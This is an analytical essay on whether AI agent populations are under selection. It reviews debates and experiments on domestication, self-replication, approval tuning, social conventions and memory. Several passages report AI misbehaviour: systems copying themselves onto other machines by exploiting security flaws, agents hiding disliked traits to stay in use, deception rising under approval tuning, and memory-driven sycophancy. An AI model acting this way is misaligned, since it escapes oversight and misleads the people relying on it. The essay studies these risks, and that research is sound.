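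Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domesticated animals. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. The traits that selection produces then depend on what the breeders want. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. But domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how lethal they are.

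Hendrycks mentions the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix and sets it aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it makes no difference to Lewontin's conditions. They object that his prediction of selfishness assumes that nobody guides selection, and that he has therefore changed the meaning of "natural selection" mid-argument. This is a good objection to the inference that selection will make agents selfish, but it doesn't challenge the claim that they are under selection. A comparison with dog breeding assumes selection, since breeders shape dogs by deciding which ones have puppies.

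Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice about what to select for. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer even though airlines competed hard, because passengers wanted safe flights and regulators insisted on them. They make much the same argument about nuclear power. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, because it has a far wider range of uses and its inner workings are harder to understand, but they don't think these differences would favour selfish systems. Aviation at least shows that competition doesn't always work against safety. Whether AI agents follow that pattern depends on whether their buyers can recognise an unsafe agent as readily as passengers can recognise an airline with a record of crashes.

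Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control over copying and variation. In passages that Boudry quotes, they point out that when model weights and agent templates are public, copying is easy and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence what spreads. They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects for docility, a downstream platform may select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters.

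Boudry replies that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from the choices of thousands of people, many of whom had no plan. Darwin called this "unconscious selection". The term fits a user who keeps a pleasant assistant because it helps with her email, without having any opinion about what assistants in general should be like. Boudry adds that many breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single type, just as dog breeders have produced many different kinds of dog.

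Users' choices cancel out only if their tastes balance out. Suppose a persona file leaves an average of 1.2 copies each round among users who like its tone and 1.0 among users who don't. If half the users like flattery and half like bluntness, both kinds of file average 1.1 copies, and neither gains on the other. If 80 per cent like flattery, flattering files average 1.16 copies and blunt ones 1.04. Starting from an even split, flattering files would make up about 75 per cent of the population after ten rounds. Thousands of users can therefore push the population in one direction without coordinating, provided most of them like the same thing.

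### Traits that breeders cannot see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object to the comparison with domesticated animals mainly because breeders of AI may not stay in control. A figure caption on the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's web page *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their reasoning. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers will breed AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode that control.

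Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring about agents, because a chess program only chooses moves, while an agent can run code, send messages and edit its own files.

The two sides continued the exchange in the same journal. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked without knowledge of genetics for thousands of years. However, he and Friederich mention that breeders have sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes after a dormant gene became active again.

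If an agent does something disastrous in one run out of 10,000, a developer who tests it 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Developers can't select against a trait they have never observed, and if it comes with something they want, they will spread it by accident.

Breeders may also select for the wrong trait. In part of Lo and Zhao's model, agents generate several variants of themselves and keep the one that an evaluator ranks highest. When the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, but perhaps slowly. Selecting by a written score is therefore not automatically safer than selecting without one.

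Both sides agree that agents which copied themselves without human control would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral". Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems replicating without an explicit prompt and copying themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. They say that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but that the behaviour could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, and that attempts to eradicate them would select for the copies that were hardest to remove. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a catastrophe.

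If AIs went feral, selection would not necessarily be blind, because capable AIs might plan their own changes. Selection can also occur while people control every copy, as it does for tone in the firm whose employees copy persona files.

### The claim that some populations have no evaluator

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) describes a cooperative setting that he says has no evaluator, "not even an implicit one". His Poietic Generator is a shared canvas on which each participant controls one square and can see all the others. He conceived it in 1986 for human participants and has also run it with language-model agents since 2024. Each agent draws in a square of 20 by 20 pixels, with no score and no way to win. Its only task is to observe what is happening and do something together with the others.

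Auber contrasts the Poietic Generator with three other multi-agent systems that have no single fixed task. CORAL selects solutions by their benchmark scores. Researchers assess the agents in SimWorld on whether they complete deliveries, and score pressure-field coordination on how often it solves problems with fixed constraints. He argues that an outside standard of success still selects among the behaviours that emerge in all three, whereas nothing in the Poietic Generator favours one collective outcome over another.

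But participants can select by copying one another, without any outside standard. Auber describes a kindergarten class where one child drew a neat little house and within minutes the other children had filled the canvas with nearly identical ones. This was selection for neatness if they copied the house because it was neat, but the house spread by chance if they would have copied whatever appeared first.

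The experiments with agents differ in the same respect. In the first phase, 25 agents worked without constraints. Each drew its own elaborate forms, none imitated the others, and no common pattern appeared. This population may well have been free of selection. By the fourth phase, Auber had told the agents to maximise unexpectedness and minimise their prediction errors. They could see a ranking of who predicted best, and they had come to imitate some agents more than others. If they preferred to imitate the better predictors, a pattern's chance of spreading depended on how well its maker predicted, which is selection on patterns.

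Auber notes that he never specified what the canvas should look like. His more exact claim is that there was "no externally specified collective end-state", which seems true of all four phases but is compatible with selection. He applies a stricter standard to r/place, a Reddit canvas where over a million people placed coloured pixels. He says it only appeared to lack goals, when organised groups and bots were defending established images. His own fourth phase could fail a similar test, because it has a visible ranking that guides imitation.

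Evaluation can also occur without selection, as when a researcher scores agents on their deliveries and then leaves them all running. Of Auber's three comparisons, only CORAL, as he describes it, clearly involves selection. If no agent in the Poietic Generator is ever removed or duplicated, there is no selection on the agents in any phase, even while some of their drawings spread at the expense of others.

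### Whether agents with nothing at stake can be selected

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), researchers at Amazon Web Services, argue in *Same Method, Different Task* that cooperation and cheating exist only among agents that could gain by acting against the group. They accept that populations of language-model agents show emergent behaviour, including shared conventions, but call such agents "predictors, not parties". In their view, a model that has learned to predict text bears no consequences from the interactions it describes, so it can reproduce what cooperation looks like without having anything to lose.

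A lack of interests doesn't prevent agents from being selected, and Downes and colleagues don't conclude that it does. Lewontin's conditions for selection don't include having interests. Boudry and Friederich observe that cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people found them cute, and no spaniel had to want floppy ears for that to happen. People can likewise copy one persona file more often than another, even though neither file wants anything.

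In a pilot experiment by Downes and colleagues, 540 agents from three model families withdrew resources from a shared store over eight periods. In one condition, each agent began with a reserve of 50 and lost 20 per period, and the software permanently removed it if the reserve reached zero. An agent therefore had to withdraw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive. Between 22 per cent (Claude) and 32 per cent (Nova) withdrew too little and went bankrupt. An agent's behaviour determined whether it stayed, regardless of whether it had anything at stake psychologically.

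Even if the experimenters had copied the survivors, the agents would not have evolved. Within each family, all the agents ran on one model, and the experimenters did not give them different personas, so the differences in how much they withdrew probably came from random sampling and from what happened during play. A fresh copy of a survivor would have been no more likely to survive than a fresh copy of a bankrupt agent. The pilot lacked inheritance, and giving the agents interests would not have supplied it. If survivors had passed on their memories or instructions, the next group might have withdrawn more.

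The evidence for the broader argument is limited. When asked how they would respond to others' withdrawals, none of the 540 agents chose to take the maximum. Downes and colleagues consider this consistent with agents that follow a cooperative script. But they acknowledge that the software granted every request in full and that one agent's withdrawals could not harm another, so no agent could exploit the group. The agents' answers could also be uniform because the model gives much the same answer in every role.

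Boudry makes the stronger claim that nothing about a deployed model's future propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine-learning development operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems facing survival pressures. Elsewhere, though, Boudry argues that deception has negative fitness consequences because laboratories retrain models that show it. The two claims are consistent if the consequences affect the next model and not the copy already running. But Drexler's list omits persona files, skills and memories, which people can keep or discard while the model stays the same.

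An agent's interests would affect how it responds to selection. An agent that wanted to stay in use could work out what its users reward and hide whatever they dislike. Boudry and Friederich agree that such an agent would try to subvert its own domestication, but they point out that this explanation assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to produce.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about a word

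One way to sort these disagreements is to imagine a complete record of which agents, files and memories were kept, copied or removed by people and software, and why. If two people would still disagree after reading it, they are probably disagreeing about what a word means.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Is breeding by people "natural selection"? | Word | The choice of definition, as Boudry and Friederich say themselves |
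| Does a population have an "evaluator" if its members choose whom to imitate? | Word | Whether the term covers only standards set from outside |
| Do people keep or copy agents because of particular traits, and how strongly? | Fact | Records of what people kept, copied and removed |
| Do users' tastes agree enough to push agents in one direction? | Fact | The same records, separated by user |
| Does selection for capability make agents harder to control? | Fact | Tests of both traits across successive versions |
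| Do agents now copy themselves outside human control? | Partly both | Monitoring, once people agree what counts as control |

The entry on human control is mixed because control comes in degrees. A person might approve every copy an agent makes, approve only the first, or merely be able to shut down the machine. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but will be hard to govern by until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the system around it.

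## Experiments that switch selection on and off

Only records can show whether people select among deployed agents, but in a laboratory researchers control whether selection happens. They can keep every agent regardless of its behavior, or delete agents that score badly and copy those that score well. Groups of language models have changed systematically under both conditions, so the experiments help to show which changes can't be explained without selection.

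### Chains of models that rewrite a text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) built transmission chains out of language models. The first model in a chain receives a human-written text and an instruction, and its output becomes the next model's input. The instruction is to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it for a new text, or continue it. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of model, instruction and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

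As in the chains with people, there was no selection by design, but the texts still changed a great deal. A classifier scored their toxicity from 0 to 1, and the scores soon clustered near 0. Chains of GPT-3.5 or the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while chains of GPT-4o-mini or Mixtral made them longer.

An attractor is a value that chains approach from different starting points. To find one, the researchers fit a straight line that predicts a property of the last text from the same property of the first:

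final value = I + s × initial value

The attractor then lies at I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose texts of 1,000 characters shrink to 600, while texts of 500 characters keep their length. The slope s is 0.2 and I is 400, so the attractor is at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.8. At a strength of 1, the starting text would not affect where the chain ends.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but even a weak one, with a slope of 0.95, would have counted. The differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. It was also stronger for toxicity than for the other three properties (positivity, difficulty and length). If this pattern holds for deployed agents, posts they write after reading other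 posts should converge faster than notes they only reword.

The position of an attractor depends partly on how developers trained the model. Two models trained to follow instructions settled on shorter and more difficult texts than their base versions, which had not yet had that training. Before any agent starts writing, developers can therefore influence where a population of texts will converge.

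Testing a model on a single rewrite can miss how its texts change over repeated rewrites. On the inspiration task, Mistral 7B at first seemed less toxic than the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic. A developer who chose between them based on the first output could pick the wrong one for a system in which agents keep rewriting each other's work.

In the main experiment, all the models in a chain were identical, had the same instruction, and saw only their predecessor's text, so the chains show how much text can change without selection. Deployed agents can read many texts and choose which to pass on, which could reintroduce selection.

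### Conventions that form while every agent stays

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied groups whose members meet repeatedly, unlike a chain, where each model acts once. The experiments used the naming game, in which two agents each pick a name without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The available names were ten letters of the alphabet. Each agent's prompt showed its last five encounters and its score over them, but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

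The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model and paired at random. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, and used 20 to 40 runs per model to count which letters won. Groups on all four models came to use a single letter, within about 15 rounds on three of the models and more slowly on Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

No agent dropped out or was copied, whatever its score, so there was no selection on agents. But agents did keep using some letters and abandon others. In a version with only two letters, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated a letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match in their first encounter and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. A letter that happens to be common produces more matches, so more agents keep it, and it becomes more common still. Any letter can take over after a lucky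 start, even if it has no advantage over the others.

In practice, the letters didn't have equal chances. When choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M in 50.8 per cent of first encounters and 48.7 per cent of second ones, neither of which differs significantly from half. By the third encounter, M's share was 56.3 per cent because agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it went back to Q only 45.1 per cent of the time.

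The agents thus kept M more readily than Q because of the letter itself, so there was selection on letters but not on agents. This effect would be easy to miss when testing one agent at a time, because an agent with no history shows no preference between the letters.

In a separate experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether they could overturn an established letter by adding a few agents that always used the other one. With one version of Llama 3, a single such agent in a group of 48 could overturn the weaker letter, whereas with Llama 2 these agents had to make up as much as 67 per cent of the group. A sudden change of convention among deployed agents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users' preferences have changed.

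The points in the naming game give agents a reason to agree, which makes the results harder to interpret. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) describes a version with no explicit rewards and no correct answer. In a typical run with 24 agents on GPT-4o and three possible labels, one label still took over. That label may have won through drift or through selection. The paper finds that drift is weaker in larger populations and when agents exchange more information.

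Repeated runs can show whether a label wins by chance or because it has an advantage. A single run can't, because it ends in agreement either way. If three labels have equal chances, each should win about a third of the time, so a label that wins 80 of 100 runs must have some advantage.

Agreement isn't guaranteed either. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that agents settle on a shared arbitrary choice only when the group is smaller than a critical size, which depends on the model. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) places agents on networks and classifies a group as non-converged if its match rate hasn't passed 98 per cent within 100,000 rounds.

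### Whether the agents already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agreement reported by Flint Ashery and colleagues is less spontaneous than it looks. They point out that the code contains a pruning rule: when two agents match on a name, both delete every other name from their lists. This makes another match on that name more likely, whatever the model does. The rule is a standard part of the game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the usual form, which includes this rule and also has the listener add the new name to its list after a failure.

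Barrie and Törnberg's other objection is that language models were trained on text about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted how the whole game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be reproducing published findings instead of organising themselves.

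In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that sticking to a successful choice would not produce agreement across a group. If one pair settles on A and another on F, and all four agents keep their letter, the group stays divided. When they asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a population, every response indicated one opponent. They add that a small minority could not overturn a convention if agents were only following a script of repeating what works.

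The reply is convincing about the minorities, but it doesn't rule out a role for prior knowledge. For the question of selection, that possibility matters less than the pruning rule. Even if the models agree because they learned in training how such games end, nobody has copied or removed an agent. The pruning rule, however, determines which names are kept, and the experimenters chose it. A population of deployed agents could have a different rule, and might then converge more slowly or not at all.

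### Copying the assistants that score well

Vallinder and Hughes ran an experiment in 2024 that kept the better-scoring half of the agents, and whether cooperation increased depended on the model. The agents played in pairs and in small populations, where an agent can consider its partner's reputation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* uses newer models in larger groups, where no player can tell which of the others cooperated.

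The study uses Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote strategies under a Collective attitude, from prompts such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and a Selfish attitude, from prompts such as "opportunistic". The same model then turned each strategy into a program. There were 512 programs for every combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all, and they played three games of 20 rounds:

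- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone.
- In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players contribute, and nothing if fewer do. Players who don't contribute keep a unit for themselves.
- In the common pool game, players take a little or a lot from a stock that regrows, such as a forest. If they take too much, less is left for later rounds.

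Selection works through imitation among 512 simulated users. In each generation, the software applies the Fermi rule, which is standard in evolutionary game theory:

1. Each user's assistant plays at least four games. The software adds up its rewards and rescales the total so that 0 is the least a single player could earn and 1 is the most.
2. Each user compares results with one other user, whom the software picks at random.
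3. The user copies that peer's model and attitude with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(peer's score − own score))).
4. Whether or not the user copied anyone, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that the model changes at random, and the same chance for the attitude.
5. A user whose model or attitude has changed draws a new program from the matching set. The peer's own program doesn't pass on, because the study assumes that users rarely know exactly what strategy their assistant follows.

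Suppose a user's assistant scores 0.4 and a peer's scores 0.6, with β at 1. The difference is 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so the chance that the user copies the peer is 1 / 1.82, or 55 per cent. If the peer considers copying the user instead, the chance is 45 per cent. Users therefore copy a worse assistant only slightly less often than a better one.

The slight difference adds up. If 256 users have assistants that score 0.6 and 256 have assistants that score 0.4, about half of each group will look at someone in the other group. Around 70 users will switch to the better kind and 58 to the worse, so the better kind gains about 13 users overall.

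The selection intensity, β, determines how much a difference in scores affects copying. When β is zero, users copy a peer half the time regardless of scores, which is pure drift. When β is very high, they almost always copy a peer who scores higher and almost never copy one who scores lower. In the same example, drift alone would typically shift the numbers by about 10 users per generation, so selection is weaker than drift in the second row of this table and much stronger in the last.

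| Selection intensity (β) | Chance of copying an assistant that scores 0.2 higher | Expected net gain for the better kind, out of 512 users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 51% | 3 |
| 1 | 55% | 13 |
| 4 | 69% | 49 |

The study ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. The next table gives the share of users with a Collective assistant at three values of β. The figure in brackets is welfare, scaled from 0 (the lowest total reward the group could earn) to 100 (the highest).

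| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 players | 53% (71) | 40% (65) | 18% (49) |
| Collective risk, 4 players | 26% (67) | 18% (57) | 24% (56) |
| Common pool, 4 players | 61% (83) | 56% (91) | 12% (94) |
| Public goods, 64 players | 23% (19) | 11% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Collective risk, 64 players | 24% (26) | 9% (23) | 3% (24) |
| Common pool, 64 players | 36% (24) | 19% (15) | 6% (8) |

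With no selection, the Collective share should average about 50 per cent, because random changes favour neither attitude. The four-player public goods game with weak selection comes close to this. Five of the six combinations of model and attitude each ended up with 17 or 18 per cent of users, compared with an average of about 16.7 per cent under drift alone. In groups of 64, even weak selection moved the population well away from an even split.

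Contributors lose more in larger groups. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.5 units in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. According to the study, small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective assistants, which do well together, so other users copy them.

The common pool game with four players shows that selection against cooperative instructions doesn't always harm the group. At the strongest setting, only 12 per cent of assistants were Collective, yet welfare reached 94. Selfish assistants on Gemini made up 87 per cent of the population, and Gemini's strategies manage the stock well in small groups even with a selfish prompt. Users in the simulation copy the model and the attitude together, so a selfish prompt can spread along with a harmless model.

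The Fermi rule is a strong assumption about people. Under it, a user still copies another half the time when their assistants are equally good, whereas real users often stay with what they have. The study acknowledges that it leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference unrelated to rewards, and it presents its results as an indication of risks, not a forecast.

### An economy in which agents go bankrupt

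*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) selects agents by how much money they have. The agents all run on the same unchanging model but have different prompts. Each agent has one prompt that tells it when to act, another that tells it what to do, a fixed bid, and a balance. At every step of a task, the agents whose prompts tell them to act enter an auction. The highest bidder wins, pays its bid to the previous winner, and collects any reward that its action brings.

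Suppose agent A wins the first step with a bid of 3, which goes to the house because nobody acted before A. Agent B wins the second step with a bid of 5, pays that to A and completes the task for a reward of 10. A gains 2 and B gains 5, so A profits from helping B complete the task even though B receives the reward.

Between tasks, each agent may also have to pay rent, and the software deletes any agent whose balance falls below zero. It makes new agents by slightly changing the prompts of rich ones or by amending the prompts of bankrupt ones. A new agent's first bid is just above its rivals' bids, so it gets to act at least once.

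On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the group started with planners, executors and verifiers that could each write only short outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the group's accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent before training to 57.0 per cent in the best run. A single agent using the same model without these restrictions had an official score of 51.9 per cent. The group's average over runs was 43.9 per cent, well above its starting accuracy but below the single agent's score.

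It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from selection. Qi and colleagues raised the rent and changed the size of the rewards, and average accuracy fell to between 39.0 and 41.8 per cent, but these changes alter selection pressure without removing it. A language model also rewrites prompts to correct earlier failures, which could improve the group even if wealth had no effect on which agents survived. A bankrupt agent can leave an improved successor, so deletion doesn't necessarily end its line. Deleting agents at random while keeping the same prompt rewriting would separate the effect of selection from the effect of the rewriting.

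Qi and colleagues describe the process as free of centralised supervision. No central program ranks the agents, but the designers wrote the task rewards that determine which agents get rich. The economy is therefore closer to a search guided by a score than to an ecosystem in which nobody has defined success.

The researchers switch selection off when they test the trained group. Auctions still decide which agent acts, but there are no payments, deletions or new agents. Past selection still explains why the group contains these agents and not others. A company that tries out many configurations and then runs the best ones unchanged would be in the same position.

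### Tuning a model on an audience's approval

Users may also keep an agent because they like its answers, whether or not those answers are true. El and Zou studied this kind of pressure in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by tuning models to win sales, votes or engagement. Deceptive content rose along with the models' success.

Tuning agents on approval, like letting users choose among them, favours whatever the audience responds to. Accuracy affects the result only if the audience checks for it. If exaggerated sales pitches win more customers, both processes will tend to produce more exaggeration.

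Tuning alters the model itself, so everyone who later uses that model gets the altered behaviour. A user who drops an honest assistant for a flattering one changes only which configuration she runs, and the models available to her stay the same until a developer responds to choices like hers. Tuning can also make a model more deceptive than it was at the start, whereas a user can't choose a deceptive assistant if every available one is equally honest.

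Tuning is also much better at detecting a slight preference. Suppose an audience prefers the exaggerated version of a pitch in 55 comparisons out of 100. A customer who compares the two once will still choose the honest version 45% of the time. A developer who collects 1,000 such comparisons will almost certainly find a majority for exaggeration and can train every copy of the model to exaggerate. An experiment with tuning may therefore overstate how quickly scattered users would push agents in the same direction. Such an experiment is closest to deployment when developers train new models on users' ratings.

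### From the laboratory to deployed agents

A selection experiment can show that a particular retention rule is enough to produce an effect. For example, when simulated users imitate whoever earns most, selfish assistants can take over large groups. But the experimenters built the imitation into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of whether the owners of real assistants behave that way. The chains and naming games confirm that convergence alone isn't evidence of selection.

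The most informative design would run the same agents under three conditions, with the same memory updates and rewriting in each. In the first, all the agents would continue. In the second, the software would copy agents at random, and in the third, it would copy them by score. Selection would be necessary for a change that appeared only in the third condition, but not for one that appeared in all three. The simulated market study with a neutral condition uses part of this design.

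Even then, the strength of selection in deployment, β, would have to be measured outside the laboratory. Under the Fermi rule, it depends on how much more often people switch to better assistants than to worse ones. If users who compare assistants switch to one that scores 0.2 higher 1.22 times as often as to one that scores 0.2 lower, β is about 1. This holds even if they rarely switch, although the population would then change more slowly. Estimating β would take records of which assistants people left, which they switched to and how well each had worked for them.

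## Experiments on what agents keep in memory

An agent's memory may be under selection even while its owner keeps the same agent and model. Several experiments have tested how much an agent's behaviour can change through memory alone, with the model's weights (the numbers set in training) held fixed.

### The memory cycle

Many agents store each past task as a record that pairs a request with what the agent did about it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe how agents use and replace these records:

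1. A request arrives, and the software searches the store for the records with the most similar requests.
2. It puts those records into the prompt as examples.
3. The model handles the new request, usually in much the same way as in the examples.
4. A rule decides whether to add the new request and response to the store.
5. Another rule may later delete records, and some systems also have a model merge or summarise them.

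Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a request resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following.

The cycle can meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection, with records as the individuals. Records differ, a new record resembles those the model imitated, and some records leave more descendants than others. Suppose a travel assistant has one record of booking the cheapest hotel and another of booking the closest. If users complain about long walks, and the memory keeps only records of bookings that drew no complaint, records of close hotels will multiply.

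The comparison with evolution is weak in some respects. All the records belong to one agent, so selection among them doesn't affect which agents people keep. Few records are true copies, since each answers a new request. Many also have several parents, because an agent may retrieve more than one record for a task. Of the three agents that Xiong and colleagues tested, one retrieves a single record per task, another retrieves three, and the third retrieves four. An analyst could credit each of four parents with a quarter of the new record, but the model may have followed only one of them. An agent can also deliberately rewrite a bad note instead of waiting for a better one to displace it.

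### Adding and deleting records

Xiong and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records in memory and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

The researchers compared a fixed store with three rules for adding records. One rule added everything, a second added what a language model judged to be good, and a third added only what matched the benchmark's correct answer closely enough. They also tested two rules for deletion. One deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period, and the other deleted records if the tasks that used them had gone badly on average. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

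| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed store | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Add what a model approves | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| The same, and delete rarely retrieved records | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
| The same, and delete records with poor results | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
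| Add what matches the correct answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| The same, and delete rarely retrieved records | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| The same, and delete records with poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |

Adding every record to memory made two of the three agents perform worse than adding none, and hardly affected the third. Adding only correct work improved all three. The model was the same throughout, so the retention rule alone produced large differences in later behaviour.

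Strict selection also leaves a smaller store, but errors in the records seem to matter more than the number of records. Deleting rarely retrieved records removed about 70 per cent of EHRAgent's strictly selected store and hardly changed its accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced AgentDriver's stored outputs with correct ones. Adding every record then worked about as well as adding only those the model approved, despite the larger store.

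When the researchers added noise to AgentDriver's initial records, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks, even when it saved no new records. The drop came solely from imitating the noisy records. If the agent also saves its faulty output, it can imitate those new errors in later tasks.

Deleting records with poor results helped all three agents when the evaluator had the right answers. With a language model as the evaluator, the same rule lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy by more than seven points. The first evaluator stood in for a human who checks every result, and few deployed agents have such a reviewer.

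### What happens to a claim when an agent writes it down

Personal agents also save what users tell them, which may be false. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to side with a user at the expense of accuracy. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models with OpenClaw and a similar framework, Hermes-Agent.

In each task, a user makes a claim during a five-turn chat. The software then wipes the conversation and opens a new chat with three neutral questions. The agent can carry the claim over only in notes it chose to write. In one example, a user insists that discarding belongings is always wrong and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent records this as the user's preference. Later, when the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item.

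A second language model scored the answers on four measures, such as whether they sided with the claim or treated it as fact. The average failure rate was 35.6 per cent when the agent hadn't saved the claim and 68.1 per cent when it had. Mao and colleagues recorded three changes at the moment of writing:

- The claim becomes a lasting note. Depending on the model, this happened in 20 to 73 per cent of runs on Hermes-Agent and 10 to 54 per cent on OpenClaw.
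- It gains authority. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded a passing remark as a stable preference, a background fact or a procedure to follow.
- It loses its source. In 25.0 per cent of runs, "the user said X" became simply "X", or the note dropped the user's uncertainty.

The first change can involve selection. Mao and colleagues presented the same claims in different forms. Hermes-Agent saved 74 per cent of claims when the user presented them as a signed note, but only 23 per cent when the user presented them as an opinion. OpenClaw saved 77 per cent of claims presented as procedures and 7 per cent of those presented as opinions. Since the claims were the same, their form caused the difference, and nobody had written a score that favoured procedures. The agents may partly have been following instructions, because the signed notes included cues to remember them.

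The other two changes are forms of transmission bias, and they would make notes more authoritative even if every claim were equally likely to be saved.

The 32.5-point gap between saved and unsaved claims probably overstates the effect of saving. Models that save claims readily may also be more likely to agree with them later, and some claims are easier to accept than others. The gap falls to 28.4 points within the same task and 25.3 points within the same pairing of model and framework. But each pairing ran each task only once, so neither comparison holds both the task and the model fixed.

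On Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction to one model, MiniMax-M3, not to save the claim cut the save rate from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent and the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. If each saved claim raised the chance of failure by 32.5 percentage points, the drop in saving would explain only about 3 points of the 6-point fall in failures. The notes that agents still wrote were less likely to overstate the claim, which may explain some of the rest. Asking the agent over two turns to correct or delete its note lowered the failure rate by a similar amount, although 75 per cent of the saved claims remained in the notes. Failure therefore seems to depend on how a note is worded as well as on whether it survives.

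Newer models fail less often overall. In four model families, the latest models failed in 16.8 per cent of runs without a saved claim and 40.8 per cent with one, compared with 47.3 and 75.9 per cent for their predecessors. The ratio between the two rates has grown, but the gap has narrowed from about 29 percentage points to 24. *Recalling Too Well* reports a similar effect on scientific questions, where three other memory systems made sycophancy two to four times as common as when the model was given the chat history instead.

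### Summaries and changes of model

Memory can also change because the software has to fit a long history into a short prompt. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures this. In the main experiments, an agent goes through 50 conversation sessions containing planted facts, and the researchers test it at ten checkpoints.

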